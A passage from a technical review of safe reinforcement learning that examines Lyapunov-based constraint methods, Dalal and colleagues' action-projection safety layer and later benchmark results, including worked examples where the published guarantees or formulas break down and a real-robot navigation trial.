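4. Train a policy network to reproduce those probabilities. This step is called distillation, and it gives the agent a policy for states outside the sample.

For example, suppose the budget is 5 and the networks estimate a constraint cost of 3 over an episode of 40 steps. The slack is then (5 − 3)/40 = 0.05. If Q_L is 1 higher for a shortcut than for a detour, and the baseline policy always takes the detour, the new policy may take the shortcut up to 5% of the time.

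Safe DQN estimates the task cost by assuming that the agent will choose the best permitted action probabilities from the next state on, as in value iteration, while safe DPI assumes that the agent will keep following its current policy. Chow and colleagues also suggest moving only part of the way to the new policy at each update, to make learning more stable.

They give a cheaper alternative to the linear program as well. If the objective includes a small bonus for randomness, with weight τ, the solution has the form

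π(a|x) ∝ exp(−(Q(x, a) + λ(x) Q_L(x, a))/τ),

and a one-dimensional search finds λ(x). Like the Lagrangian multiplier, λ(x) is a price on risk, but each state has its own, and the agent computes it from its current estimates before it acts.

The planning version of the Lyapunov method needs the dynamics, but the learning version does not. People often say the method needs everything to be known in advance, and one of the paper's conference reviewers read the learning version's pseudocode that way. The transition probabilities appear in the definition of Q_L, but the networks learn Q_D and Q_T from observed transitions, so the agent never needs the probabilities themselves. It doesn't need a map of the obstacles either, but it must observe the constraint cost after each step and know the budget. The safety guarantee also requires a starting policy that already respects the budget.

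### Results without a model

Chow and colleagues ran the learning algorithms with budgets of 1 and 5 and with two kinds of observation. The agent received either its position alone, as a list with one entry per cell, or a colour picture of the whole grid. The list doesn't show the obstacles, so an agent that receives it can discover them only from the costs. Runs lasted about 20,000 episodes of 100 steps. The agent trained on stored experience after every episode and replaced its baseline policy after every 50, or about 400 times per run.

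Safe DQN and safe DPI solved all four versions of the task, sometimes with returns similar to those of the same algorithms without a constraint. Chow and colleagues report that once an algorithm found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe. The Lagrangian versions often had lower returns and exceeded the budget more often during training. With a budget of 5 and position lists, they did not stay safe throughout training. Their results depended heavily on the initial conditions.

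The comparison favored the Lagrangian method in one respect, because Chow and colleagues chose its multiplier through an extensive search. On a real vehicle, each value tried would require another training run that might be unsafe. When the algorithm learned the multiplier instead, the results were similar or worse.

In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, Satija and colleagues later compared a Lyapunov-based method with their own on a 12 by 12 grid with pits in 30% of the cells and a budget that covered two pits. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, their method kept to the constraint better than the Lyapunov method but earned a somewhat lower return. Although they were testing a rival to their own proposal, the result suggests that the learned version of the Lyapunov method can exceed its budget even on a small grid.

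### The start of training

Chow and colleagues' pseudocode takes a policy within the budget as its input, but in the experiments they started the learning algorithms from a randomised policy, "to make the tasks more challenging". A vehicle moving at random for 100 steps over a grid with 30% obstacles would hit up to about 30 of them, six times the larger budget and thirty times the smaller one. The experiments are therefore evidence that the method can keep an agent safe once it has found a safe policy, but they don't show safe exploration from the first episode.

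When the starting policy is over budget, the formula for the slack ε gives a negative number. With an expected cost of 30, a budget of 5 and 100 steps, ε is −0.25. The linear program then requires a policy that lowers the expected Q_L by at least 0.25 in every state. If that were possible everywhere and the estimates were exact, a single update would bring the agent within its budget. But in a state where all actions are about equally risky, no choice lowers Q_L by that much, so the linear program has no solution. The safety proof doesn't cover the period when the agent is over budget, so it puts no limit on how long that period lasts or how much harm the agent does in it.

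### How network errors break the proof

Even with a safe start, the guarantee depends on the networks' errors being low, and one can work out how low. Suppose L is still within the budget at the starting state, but errors let through a policy that fails the Lyapunov condition by up to e in every state. The chain of inequalities that proved safety then gives

D(π) ≤ d0 + T e,

where T is now the largest possible number of steps. With 100 steps and a budget of 1, an error of just 0.01 per step can double the expected constraint cost.

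Errors of that size are easy to make because the slack is small. In the earlier example, the true Q_L of the shortcut was 1 higher than that of the detour, so a slack of 0.05 allowed the agent to take the shortcut 5% of the time. If the network estimates the difference as 0.1, the linear program allows the shortcut 50% of the time. The expected cost then rises by 0.5 at that junction, ten times the slack. If each of the 40 steps exceeded its slack by the same 0.45, the expected cost would be 5 + 40 × 0.45 = 23.

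Such errors don't average out either, because the linear program favors actions with a low task cost that pass the test, and these tend to be the ones whose danger the network underestimates. Distillation adds a further error, because the policy network only approximates the probabilities that passed.

Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, measured how much such errors matter in a related problem. Their agent uses the Lyapunov method to learn which states are safe. A state is safe if some policy keeps the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state from it to at most 20%. To express this limit as a budget, they add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has entered a forbidden state, and they assign a cost of 1 only to the first entry, so the expected total cost equals the probability of failure. Chow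 and colleagues describe the same technique in their appendix.

Huh and Yang also changed how the agent explores. A cautious policy rarely visits the edge of the estimated safe region, so the estimates there stay poor. They therefore trained a second policy, the most dangerous one that still passes the Lyapunov test, and used it to collect experience. If fewer than 80% of the last 100 episodes were safe, the agent went back to its safest policy.

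Without approximation error, this method is provably safe throughout learning, and the region it marks as safe only grows. Huh and Yang write that in practice these guarantees "cannot be strictly satisfied". In tests on a simulated two-joint robot arm, an ordinary learning algorithm wrongly marked 7.30% of all states as safe. The Lyapunov method reduced this to 5.22%, and adding the exploratory policy reduced it to 4.10%, on average over ten runs. These errors are dangerous because an agent that relied on the results would treat unsafe states as safe to enter. The method also missed many safe states. Its best run on the arm identified 77.7% of the safe states. A much simpler problem had only a position and a speed, and the agent stored its estimates in a table instead of a network. There the method found 44% of the safe states on average after 100 million steps, compared with 34% for the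 ordinary algorithm.

The Lyapunov condition reduced the errors, but there was no proof that they were small enough. Kushwaha and Biron's 2026 review still lists as unsolved whether a Lyapunov function remains valid when a neural network approximates it, and whether it remains valid when the agent meets states unlike those it trained on.

### Estimating the uncertainty

One response is to let the agent estimate how unsure it is. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, added a second safety check to safe DQN. They train an ensemble of networks, each on a different random resample of the agent's experience, to predict the probability that a planned sequence of actions will break the constraint. They also switch off random units in the networks, a technique called dropout, to obtain more varied predictions. If the predictions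 for a sequence disagree, the agent has little relevant experience of it. The agent chooses the sequence that minimises

λ_e × (mean predicted probability) + λ_v × (standard deviation of the predictions).

A Transformer, a type of network that processes a whole sequence at once, supplies a memory of earlier steps.

Jeddi and colleagues repeated Chow and colleagues' learning tests with the same budgets, observations and network sizes. In their runs, safe DQN reached a safe policy only at the end of training, whereas their method was within the budget from the early episodes and reached high returns sooner. This fits Chow and colleagues' claim that the policies stay safe once the agent has found a safe one, but suggests that finding one can take most of the run.

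A harder task used a 16 by 16 grid, where eight obstacles moved at random and the agent saw only a window of 5 by 8 cells. The budget was 10 hits. Safe DQN again became safe only at the end, the two Lagrangian methods never became safe, and the new method learned a safe policy with a high return.

The ensemble estimates uncertainty about future violations, not about the Lyapunov function, so it does not repair the proof. It also has to learn from the agent's own experience, and an untrained ensemble has no information about where the obstacles are, so it is unclear why the method was safe so early. Testing the ensemble and the memory separately might have explained this, but Jeddi and colleagues did not do so. They also report setting λ_v to −2000. Unless the minus sign is a misprint, the agent preferred the sequences whose risk it was least sure about, which is the opposite of the risk-averse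 behaviour they describe.

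## A correction layer that projects unsafe actions

The grid-world vehicle chose among four moves, and its safety budget limited only an average. Many machines instead take continuous actions, such as setting a torque or a valve position, and have limits that must hold at every step. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) proposed a safety layer for such machines. After the policy picks an action, this layer runs a short calculation that changes the action as little as possible if it is unsafe, before the machine carries it out.

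The safety function here is a signal that sensors can read in every state, such as a temperature or a distance, with a fixed limit on it. The designer has to supply both, but does not need to know how actions affect the signal. A neural network learns these effects from data before reinforcement learning starts.

### The linear model and the projection

Write c(s) for the signal in state s, C for its limit and a for the action, which is a list of numbers. Dalal and colleagues predict the signal one step later as

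c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a,

where g(s) holds one sensitivity for each component of the action, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The network computes g(s) from the state, so the sensitivities can differ between states. Within one state, however, doubling the action always doubles the predicted change. Training the network takes only records of a state, an action and the next state. These can come from the logs of an old controller, even if nobody can describe mathematically how it made its decisions.

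In a given state, the actions with c + g·a ≤ C fill one side of a flat boundary, a region that mathematicians call a half-space. If the policy's proposed action μ is on the allowed side, the layer leaves it alone. If not, the nearest allowed action lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there runs perpendicular to it, along g. The corrected action is therefore μ − λg for some number λ. Substituting this into the boundary equation c + g·a = C gives

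λ = (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g).

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit.

For example, suppose an agent sets a ball's velocity every half second. The signal is the distance the ball has moved in the direction (0.6, 0.8), towards a slanting wall at 1.0 metres, and its limit is 0.9 metres. In half a second, the ball moves half a metre for each metre per second of velocity, so g is half the direction vector, (0.3, 0.4). The signal is now 0.8 metres, and the policy proposes the velocity μ = (1, 0.5).

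1. The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.3, which is 0.4 over the limit.
2. Since g·g = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, λ = 0.4/0.25 = 1.6.
3. The corrected velocity is (1, 0.5) − 1.6 × (0.3, 0.4) = (0.52, −0.14), which takes the ball to exactly 0.9.

The ball's speed towards the wall drops from 1.0 to 0.2 metres per second, while its speed along the wall stays at 0.5.

An earlier method, *OptLayer* (2017), also moved each action to the nearest safe one, but it had to run an iterative solver every time. Dalal and colleagues point out that it also needed experts to write the constraints by hand. The closed formula takes three lines of code and almost no computing time. Dalal and colleagues also tried an ordinary network that predicts the signal from the state and action together. It corrected actions successfully, but each correction required a slow numerical search with settings that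 were hard to tune.

### Two walls at once

When there are several safety signals, Dalal and colleagues compute a λ for each and apply only the correction with the largest λ. They assume that at most one constraint is active at a time, meaning that the best safe action reaches at most one limit. They justify this by arguing that an agent moving among obstacles has only one nearest obstacle.

This fails in a corner. Suppose the ball is at (0.8, 0.8), with walls at 1.0 and limits at 0.9 in both directions, and the policy proposes the velocity (1, 0.8). The multipliers are 1.6 for the right-hand wall and 1.2 for the top wall. The layer corrects only for the right-hand wall, which has the larger multiplier, and outputs (0.2, 0.8). This velocity sends the ball through the top wall to (0.9, 1.2). The exact solution is (0.2, 0.2).

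In a corner sharper than a right angle, correcting for one wall can make the ball hit the other. Suppose the sensitivities are (0, 0.5) and (0.3, −0.4), and the ball is 0.1 short of both limits. The policy proposes (1, 1), which would break only the first limit. The layer changes this to (1, 0.2), which satisfies the first limit but exceeds the second by 0.12. That limit is only 0.1 in front of the wall, so the ball hits the wall. The exact solution, (0.6, 0.2), satisfies both limits.

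The formula can fail even when only one constraint is active, because λ depends on the units of the signal. Suppose the action is a single number and the agent proposes 1. One signal has sensitivity 1 and allows actions up to 0, and another has sensitivity 0.1 and allows actions up to 0.5. The multipliers are 1 and 5, so the layer applies the second correction and outputs 0.5, which breaks the first limit. The published proof doesn't cover this case because it evaluates the other limits at the corrected action, while the formula uses the proposed one. Choosing the constraint with the largest correction, λ times the length of g, would fix the formula. The error probably made no difference in the experiments, where an action moves the agent equally far towards any wall, but it could matter in a plant with one limit on temperature and another on pressure.

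Dalal and colleagues suggest two ways to handle several active constraints. One is to try every combination of possibly active constraints and keep the best safe result, which is practical if few can be active together. The other is to merge signals, for instance by using the distance to the nearer of two walls. They tried merging only in their simplest task, where it gave similar results.

### The Ball and Spaceship experiments

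Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In Ball-1D and Ball-3D, the agent sets the velocity of a ball to follow a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. In Spaceship-Corridor and Spaceship-Arena, the agent fires thrusters to reach a fixed target. The corridor has two parallel walls, the arena has four walls in a diamond, and touching a wall ends the episode. For each task, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions and fitted the linear model to the resulting data, using a network with only 10 hidden neurons.

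The experiments used DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions. They compared DDPG alone, DDPG with the layer, and DDPG with reward shaping, which penalizes the agent for coming too close to a wall. Reward shaping was tested with six penalty margins from 0.08 to 0.23, in spaces about 1 unit wide, and the comparison used the best margin for each task. Every configuration ran with 10 random seeds.

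With the correction layer, the agent broke no limits in any task or seed. Plain DDPG ended many episodes by hitting a wall, as did the shaped version at every margin. The best margin varied across tasks with no clear pattern. These counts come from evaluation episodes that alternated with training episodes, so they may miss violations during training. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions, and noise added after the correction can push a safe action back over the boundary.

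The agent with the layer also earned the most reward, and in the Spaceship tasks it was the only one that learned to reach the target. The ship receives 1,000 points at the target and nothing elsewhere, and each crash sends it back to the start. Without the layer, an untrained agent nearly always crashes before reaching the target, so it rarely gets the reward it needs to learn. The layer steers the ship away from the walls until it reaches the target by chance. Reward shaping worsened the results, since the agent collected large penalties and still did not find the target.

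This benefit depends on the task. Where unsafe behaviour itself earns reward, the layer necessarily lowers the return. In a later comparison by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, a four-legged robot earns more reward by exceeding its speed limit. Its average return was 936 with a safety layer and 1,382 without any constraint.

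Projection can also weaken the learning signal. In the slanting-wall example, the layer turns both (1, 0.5) and (1.3, 0.9) into (0.52, −0.14), so the agent receives the same reward for either and cannot tell which was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They find it more harmful when the learning algorithm computes its updates through the layer than when it treats the layer as part of the environment. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

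### What the zero leaves out

The count of zero breaches excludes the 1,000 pretraining episodes, each of which ran until time was up or the agent hit a limit. On a real machine, collecting data this way could cause hundreds of breaches before the protected learning begins. Dalal and colleagues reply that plant operators set a cautious limit well inside the dangerous one, and that a conservative backup controller takes over when the plant crosses it. A breach then reduces efficiency but does no damage. This is reasonable for a cooling plant, but it means the method needs a trusted backup controller as well as a safety signal and a limit.

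Using old logs would avoid the breaches, but the logs may not be varied enough. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by holding one random action for a whole episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer performed worse. They conclude that the data must be exploratory. The logs of a careful controller, which rarely goes near a limit or takes an unusual action, may have the same weakness.

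The layer also restricted the space the agent could use. In the Ball tasks it began correcting 0.1 from each wall, which leaves 80% of the line in one dimension and 51% of the cube in three. In the Spaceship tasks the margin was 0.05. The lost space mattered little in the Ball tasks because the target never appeared within 0.2 of a wall. A warehouse robot that has to fetch goods from shelves along the wall would be hindered more. The target's placement also gave the agent little reason to move the ball into a corner, so the tasks were only a mild test of the one-constraint assumption.

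Of the later tests described here, only a student course project, *CS780 Project* by Dutta, Basak and Gaur, re-ran the original tasks. They report faster learning with the layer, but zero violations in only some of the environments.

In larger comparisons under different conditions, the layer gave much less protection. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the layer on six simulated tasks with five seeds each. The table gives the average share of time steps that broke the limit after training.

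| Task | No safety method | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12.9% | 7.0% |
| Drone following a circular path | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear model and the layer's correction, which looks only one step ahead. But they also removed two things that Dalal and colleagues relied on, a smooth safety signal and pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' signal was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so it did not rise as the agent approached danger. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which describes the software, reports that the linear model was trained alongside the policy instead of beforehand. The results therefore show that the layer performs poorly without these two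 things, but are weaker evidence of how it performs with them.

*Safe Online Exploration with Nonlinear Constraints*, a 2021 workshop paper by Quint, Howell and colleagues, also used a yes-or-no signal and no pretraining, but reported the opposite failure. Partway through training, the linear layer became so cautious that it sometimes kept the robot from doing anything useful. A nonlinear layer avoided this in two of three tasks and recovered from a partial collapse in the third. However, it reduced the rate of unsafe steps by only about 10% or somewhat more compared with no layer, and it took up to 200 milliseconds per action, which is too slow for many robots.

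The linear layer's performance also depends on how close to linear the robot's dynamics are. In *GUARD*, a benchmark by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), the layer worked well on a drone and a three-joint arm. Constraint violations rose sharply on a four-legged "ant", whose movements depend on its joint torques in a highly nonlinear way. The first third of training ran without protection, to collect data for the model.

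### Momentum and one-step lookahead

A one-step prediction is enough if the next action can undo whatever the last one did. The ball meets this condition because the agent sets its velocity directly and can stop it at any time. A body with momentum, such as the car from the earlier example, keeps moving. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the car covers 2 metres in a control step of 0.1 seconds, so even a perfect one-step prediction would first show a breach about 2 metres from the wall. Full braking from there reduces the distance travelled in the next step by only 2.5 centimetres, and the car hits the wall at about 19.5 m/s.

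The linear model also has no term for drift. If the thrust is zero, it predicts no change in the signal, however fast the spaceship is coasting towards a wall. The layer therefore depends on its margin. Once the ship enters it, the formula gives a thrust away from the wall, but whether the ship stops in time depends on its speed. Dalal and colleagues say that they choose the margins to allow for inertia, and that the method suits systems in which one or a few steps of correction are enough.

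A fixed margin of 40 metres would be enough at 20 m/s but far more than necessary at 1 m/s, where the car needs only 10 centimetres. A better signal would be the car's position plus its stopping distance, x + v²/10. As long as that sum is short of the wall, full braking is a safe action, so one step of lookahead is enough. But defining this signal requires knowledge of the brakes and the road, which Dalal and colleagues wanted the designer not to need.

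In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) use this approach for a simulated drone in a maze. Their layer limits position and velocity together, so the drone starts braking before a bend. They trained the policy to imitate an expert controller, not by reinforcement learning, but they tested the layer on policies at every stage of training. Before training, every flight without the layer hit a wall and no flight with it did, though none reached the goal either. The layer needs a map, a route planner and a model of the drone's motion, and its guarantee does not cover gusts of wind. Even when the policy had been trained on the full dataset, the layer changed about two fifths of its proposed actions.

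Other methods predict further ahead. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) predicts up to a walking robot's next footstep, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a network to predict safety over a longer horizon. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a suitable signal by querying a simulator. The algorithm had no violations on the Safety Gym benchmark and earned about 95% of the reward of leading safe learning methods. However, a designer with an accurate simulator could also do the dangerous part of the learning in the simulator.

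### When no action satisfies every limit

Safety is hardest to maintain when an agent has momentum and must satisfy several constraints at once. An agent that controls its own velocity can usually stop and stay safe. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) shows that a body with momentum may have no plan that both avoids an obstacle and stays within a lane boundary, and that its stopping distance then determines which constraint it violates.

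Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, 2021) tested this combination with three simulated agents that control their own acceleration and must not collide. They kept the linear model but dropped the one-constraint assumption and used a general solver. The agents never collided under normal conditions. The researchers then made the task harder by either disturbing the agents at random or starting them in unsafe positions. The solver found no safe action on at least one step in 56.7% of episodes with disturbances and 20.9% of those with unsafe starts.

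Their remedy was to let the solver exceed each limit by an amount e_j ≥ 0 at a high price:

minimise ‖a − μ‖² + 1000 × Σ e_j subject to c_j + g_j·a ≤ C_j + e_j for every constraint j.

If the penalty is high enough, this version gives the same action as the strict one whenever a safe action exists, and otherwise it keeps the violation small. It reduced collisions during training by about 98% compared with no layer, while the strict version reduced them by 42% with disturbances and 84% with unsafe starts. The agents still collided about 3,900 times in 8,000 training episodes, roughly once every two episodes. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' pseudocode adds the exploration noise after the projection, so the layer does not check the action that the agents actually take.

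A quadrotor has only three torques to choose, so trying every combination of constraints is practical. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for four limits on tilt and one condition that damps rotation, which gives 26 combinations per step. On the path used for training, the exact version never exceeded the 60° roll limit. Its average sideways error was 0.069 metres, compared with 0.157 for an unconstrained agent, and it learned faster. But when the drone started far from its path, it rolled to as much as 99.9° and stayed over the limit for up to nine steps in a row. With a simpler layer that had only the tilt limits, the drone reached 68.7°.

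These breaches happened even though the solver always found a torque that satisfied all five conditions. The likely reason is that the optimisation does not limit the torque, so it can choose one that the motors cannot deliver. Dalal and colleagues' formula also omits actuator limits. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (2026) measures how often such limits override the projection for a robot arm with a limit on contact force. The final clipping of actions to the arm's permitted range did so on 1.6% to 6.7% of steps, and the certificate for the force limit did not apply on those steps.

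## Lyapunov limits on continuous actions, from simulation to an office robot

Dalal and colleagues' safety layer works with continuous actions, but it limits a safety signal only at the next step and cannot enforce a budget over a whole episode. The 2018 Lyapunov method enforces such a budget, but only for an agent that chooses from a short list of actions. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) combines the two ideas and tests the result on simulated robots and a real one.

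### Why the 2018 method needs a short list of actions

The linear program that the 2018 method solves at each state has one unknown per action, so the grid-world vehicle has four. A motor that can apply any torque within a range has infinitely many, and the sum in the Lyapunov condition becomes an integral:

∫ (π(a|x) − πB(a|x)) Q_L(x, a) da ≤ ε(x) at every state x.

As before, πB is the baseline policy, ε(x) is the slack, and Q_L(x, a) is the Lyapunov estimate for action a. When Q_L comes from a neural network, the integral usually has no exact formula. Each state also has its own condition, and there are infinitely many states because a robot's positions and speeds are continuous. Rounding the actions to a few levels does not help much with complex robots, because with ten levels for each torque, a simulated "ant" with eight torques has 100 million possible actions in every state.

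Chow and colleagues therefore switched to policy gradient methods, in which a neural network with parameters θ produces the action. The algorithm estimates from experience how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected cost, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower that cost. This avoids having to compare every action in a state. They used DDPG, which can reuse experience from earlier policies, and PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience. To keep the agent within its budget, they either limited the change in the parameters or corrected the actions.

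### Limiting the change in the parameters

Policy-parameter projection makes two approximations. It linearizes the left-hand side of the condition in θ around the current policy, and it replaces the infinitely many conditions with a single average over the states the agent visited under that policy.

With the constant slack from before, (1 − γ)(d0 − D_B(x0)), Q_L differs only by a constant from Q_D, the expected constraint cost still to come, so the agent needs to learn only Q_D. The averaged condition becomes

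D_B(x0) + (θ − θB)·G / (1 − γ) ≤ d0,

where θB holds the baseline's parameters and G is the average slope of the expected Q_D with respect to the parameters. The left-hand side is a linear forecast of the new policy's total constraint cost.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), published by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, already used this constraint. Chow and colleagues show that CPO is a special case of their method, apart from its line search, which shortens an update until it passes a check. So for PPO with a constant slack, the Lyapunov argument gives a new justification for an existing constraint. Their method's practical advantage is that it also works with DDPG, whereas CPO needs fresh experience from the current policy.

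An update can satisfy the condition on average and still violate it at a single state. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the unused budget is 5, so the slack is 0.05 at every state. The new policy drives fast through a narrow doorway, which raises the expected constraint cost by 4 there and nowhere else. If the doorway accounts for 1% of the baseline's steps, the average rise is 0.04 and the update passes, even though the rise at the doorway is 80 times the slack.

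This stays within the unused budget if the new policy visits the doorway as often as the old one did, because the total cost then rises by 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4. But the same update may also send the robot through the doorway more often, and the estimates add no cost for these extra visits because they assume the robot follows the cautious baseline once it gets there. If the doorway's share rises to 10% of steps, the total cost rises by 40, eight times the unused budget. The original condition prevents this by allowing a rise of only 0.05 at the doorway, however often the robot goes there. The algorithm does penalise large changes to the policy, which limits how far the visits can shift in one update.

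### Correcting the action

Action projection keeps a separate condition for each state and enforces it when the robot gets there. The policy network proposes an action π_θ(x), and a correction layer replaces it with the nearest action a that satisfies

g(x)·(a − πB(x)) ≤ ε(x),

where g(x) is the slope of Q_D with respect to the action, measured at the baseline action πB(x). The solution is

a = π_θ(x) − λ g(x), with λ = max(0, (g(x)·(π_θ(x) − πB(x)) − ε(x)) / (g(x)·g(x))).

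The 2019 paper prints a plus sign in front of λ, but minimising the distance gives a minus sign, as in the 2020 conference version by Chow and colleagues. Suppose the baseline action is (0, 0), the policy proposes (1, 0.5), g is (0.3, 0.4) and the slack is 0.05. Then λ is (0.5 − 0.05)/0.25 = 1.8, and the corrected action is (0.46, −0.22), which raises the predicted cost by exactly 0.05. With a plus sign, the action would be (1.54, 1.22), which raises the predicted cost by 0.95, almost twice the 0.5 increase from the uncorrected proposal.

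This layer has two advantages over Dalal and colleagues' version. The slope g comes from a network that the agent trains anyway, so it doesn't need a separate model fitted on random actions beforehand. That network also estimates constraint cost over the whole future, so a car heading for a wall can get a high estimate long before its last control step. However, the layer limits that cost only on average, and its closed-form solution still assumes at most one active constraint.

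The linear estimate is reliable only near the baseline action, and it can fail completely when the baseline is as cautious as possible. Suppose a robot is driving along the middle of a corridor, and a steering action a has an expected constraint cost of 2a², because turning either way brings the robot closer to a wall. The safest baseline goes straight ahead, with a = 0. The slope of 2a² is zero there, so the linear condition becomes 0 ≤ ε and every action passes. With a slack ε of 0.05, the true condition allows steering only up to about 0.16 in either direction, but the layer would leave a full turn of 1 uncorrected, at an expected constraint cost of 2.

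In the 2020 version, Chow and colleagues added a mixing weight η between 0 and 1, which pulls the result towards the baseline:

a = (1 − η) π_θ + η πB − λ g,

with a matching change to λ. This keeps the action closer to the point where the linear estimate holds. With η = 0.5, the robot in the corridor would make a half turn, at an expected cost of 0.5. That is still ten times the slack.

Errors in the learned Q_D add to these approximations, so Chow and colleagues write in 2020 that their algorithms "have no provable safety guarantee". They also changed "safe policies" in their 2019 abstract to "near-safe policies". As a safeguard for both projections, they propose that whenever the current policy is over budget, the algorithm should stop improving task performance and only reduce the constraint cost until the policy is back within the limit. They also suggest aiming for a budget somewhat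 below the real one.

### Four simulated tasks

Chow and colleagues tested both projections in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on four tasks.

| Task | Goal | Constraint cost | Budget per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | A two-legged robot runs fast | 1 for each step at a speed above 1 | 50, in 200 steps |
| Point-Circle | A point robot follows a circle of radius 15 | 1 for each step more than 2.5 to the left or right of the centre | 7, in 65 steps |
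| Point-Gather | A point robot collects 2 apples | 1 for each of 8 bombs it touches | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO, in 15 steps |
| Ant-Gather | A four-legged robot collects 8 apples | 1 for each of 8 bombs it touches | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO, in up to 500 steps |

Each algorithm ran with ten random seeds, and the results appear as learning curves. Both projections quickly brought the constraint cost below the limit and kept it there, with reasonable returns. Plain DDPG and PPO exceeded the limits, and the Lagrangian versions hovered around them. Action projection often learned faster than policy-parameter projection and violated the constraint less. The DDPG versions mostly learned faster than the PPO versions but controlled the constraint cost less well, so they had looser budgets in the two gathering tasks.

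On Point-Circle, the Lagrangian method with DDPG earned a much higher return than the Lyapunov methods but exceeded the budget more often. With PPO, it matched them on both measures. In the other tasks, it either earned clearly less than one of the Lyapunov methods or broke the constraint during training when the Lyapunov methods did not.

Several details weaken these results as evidence. An Ant-Gather episode has only eight bombs, so an agent cannot exceed a budget of ten unless the bombs reappear. Both gathering tasks also subtract 10 or 20 points from the reward for each bomb, so even the unconstrained agents had a reason to avoid them. The CPO baseline was Chow and colleagues' own PPO version of policy-parameter projection, without CPO's line search, so the experiments do not compare against the original algorithm. The pseudocode for policy-parameter projection also applies the action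 correction as its last step. If the experiments followed it, they did not cleanly compare the two projections.

The tuning matters most for safe exploration. Chow and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings for each algorithm, and reported the setting with the best combination of return and constraint satisfaction. A real robot would also have had to carry out the discarded runs. One of the settings was whether to use the safeguard, so the curves do not show how much of the safety came from the Lyapunov constraint and how much from repairing policies that had exceeded the constraint limit.

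### Navigation in a simulated office

The next task was closer to a real application. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away and out of sight, in a simulated 22-by-18-metre office based on a real floor plan. The robot had no map, but it observed the direction and distance of the goal, its own motion relative to the goal, and 64 noisy laser readings of the nearest obstacles, up to 5 metres away. It chose a forward speed and a turning speed five times a second.

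The constraint cost at each step was proportional to the robot's speed if an obstacle was within a small impact radius, and zero otherwise. The total over a 100-step episode was limited to 100. Chow and colleagues chose a cumulative constraint so that the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. They call the total "impact energy", although real impact energy grows with the square of the speed. The printed formula divides the cost by the number of steps, so a robot moving at 2 m/s could never get near a total of 100. The limit is presumably on some other scale, which makes it hard to say how severe a collision it allows.

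An episode counted as a success if the robot reached the goal before using up the budget. Over 50 runs, the Lyapunov methods had higher success rates than both baselines. The unconstrained agent often got closer to the goal but broke the constraint more often. The Lagrangian agent's results varied more from run to run, and in the routes Chow and colleagues inspected, it zigzagged and collided more.

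However, the average constraint cost of every algorithm, including both Lyapunov methods, settled above the limit of 100. Chow and colleagues attribute this to estimation errors and the randomness of the task, and suggest that the limit may have been too strict. That may well be why no algorithm met it, but a designer sets the limit according to how much damage is acceptable, and a safe learner is useful only if it can stay within that limit. If the agents never found a baseline policy within the limit, the safety guarantee never applied. The Lyapunov methods made a better trade-off between reaching the goal and colliding, which is useful but a much weaker result than staying within the limit.

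The advantage held in a larger simulated building, 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away. Every method succeeded less often as the distance grew, but both Lyapunov methods still succeeded more often than the unconstrained and Lagrangian agents and had lower constraint costs.

### Five hundred metres with a Fetch robot

Chow and colleagues then ran a policy trained with DDPG and action projection on a real Fetch robot in an everyday office. The robot weighs 150 kilograms and can move at up to 7 km/h, so a collision could seriously injure someone. It completed five repetitions of 12 tasks, with goals about 10 metres away on average, and travelled about 500 metres in total, through narrow corridors and past people walking around.

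Chow and colleagues report that the robot avoided both fixed obstacles and people who stepped into its path. It also wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor and the simulator did not include slipping. On several occasions when it found no clear path, it stayed where it was instead of squeezing past an obstacle. They describe this as precisely the behaviour they wanted from the Lyapunov method.

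The trial is good evidence that a policy trained in a simple simulator can drive a heavy robot around an office. It gives little evidence about the effect of the Lyapunov constraint, because no other policy drove the same routes. An unconstrained or Lagrangian policy with the same laser readings might also have stopped when its way was blocked. Sixty runs are also too few to show that collisions are rare, because even if none had a collision, the true rate could be as high as about 5% per run.

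The trial also didn't test safe exploration, since the robot did not learn during it. Chow and colleagues argue that training must be safe because engineers often run half-trained policies on the real robot to collect more data, but the safety of such policies on a real robot remains untested here.

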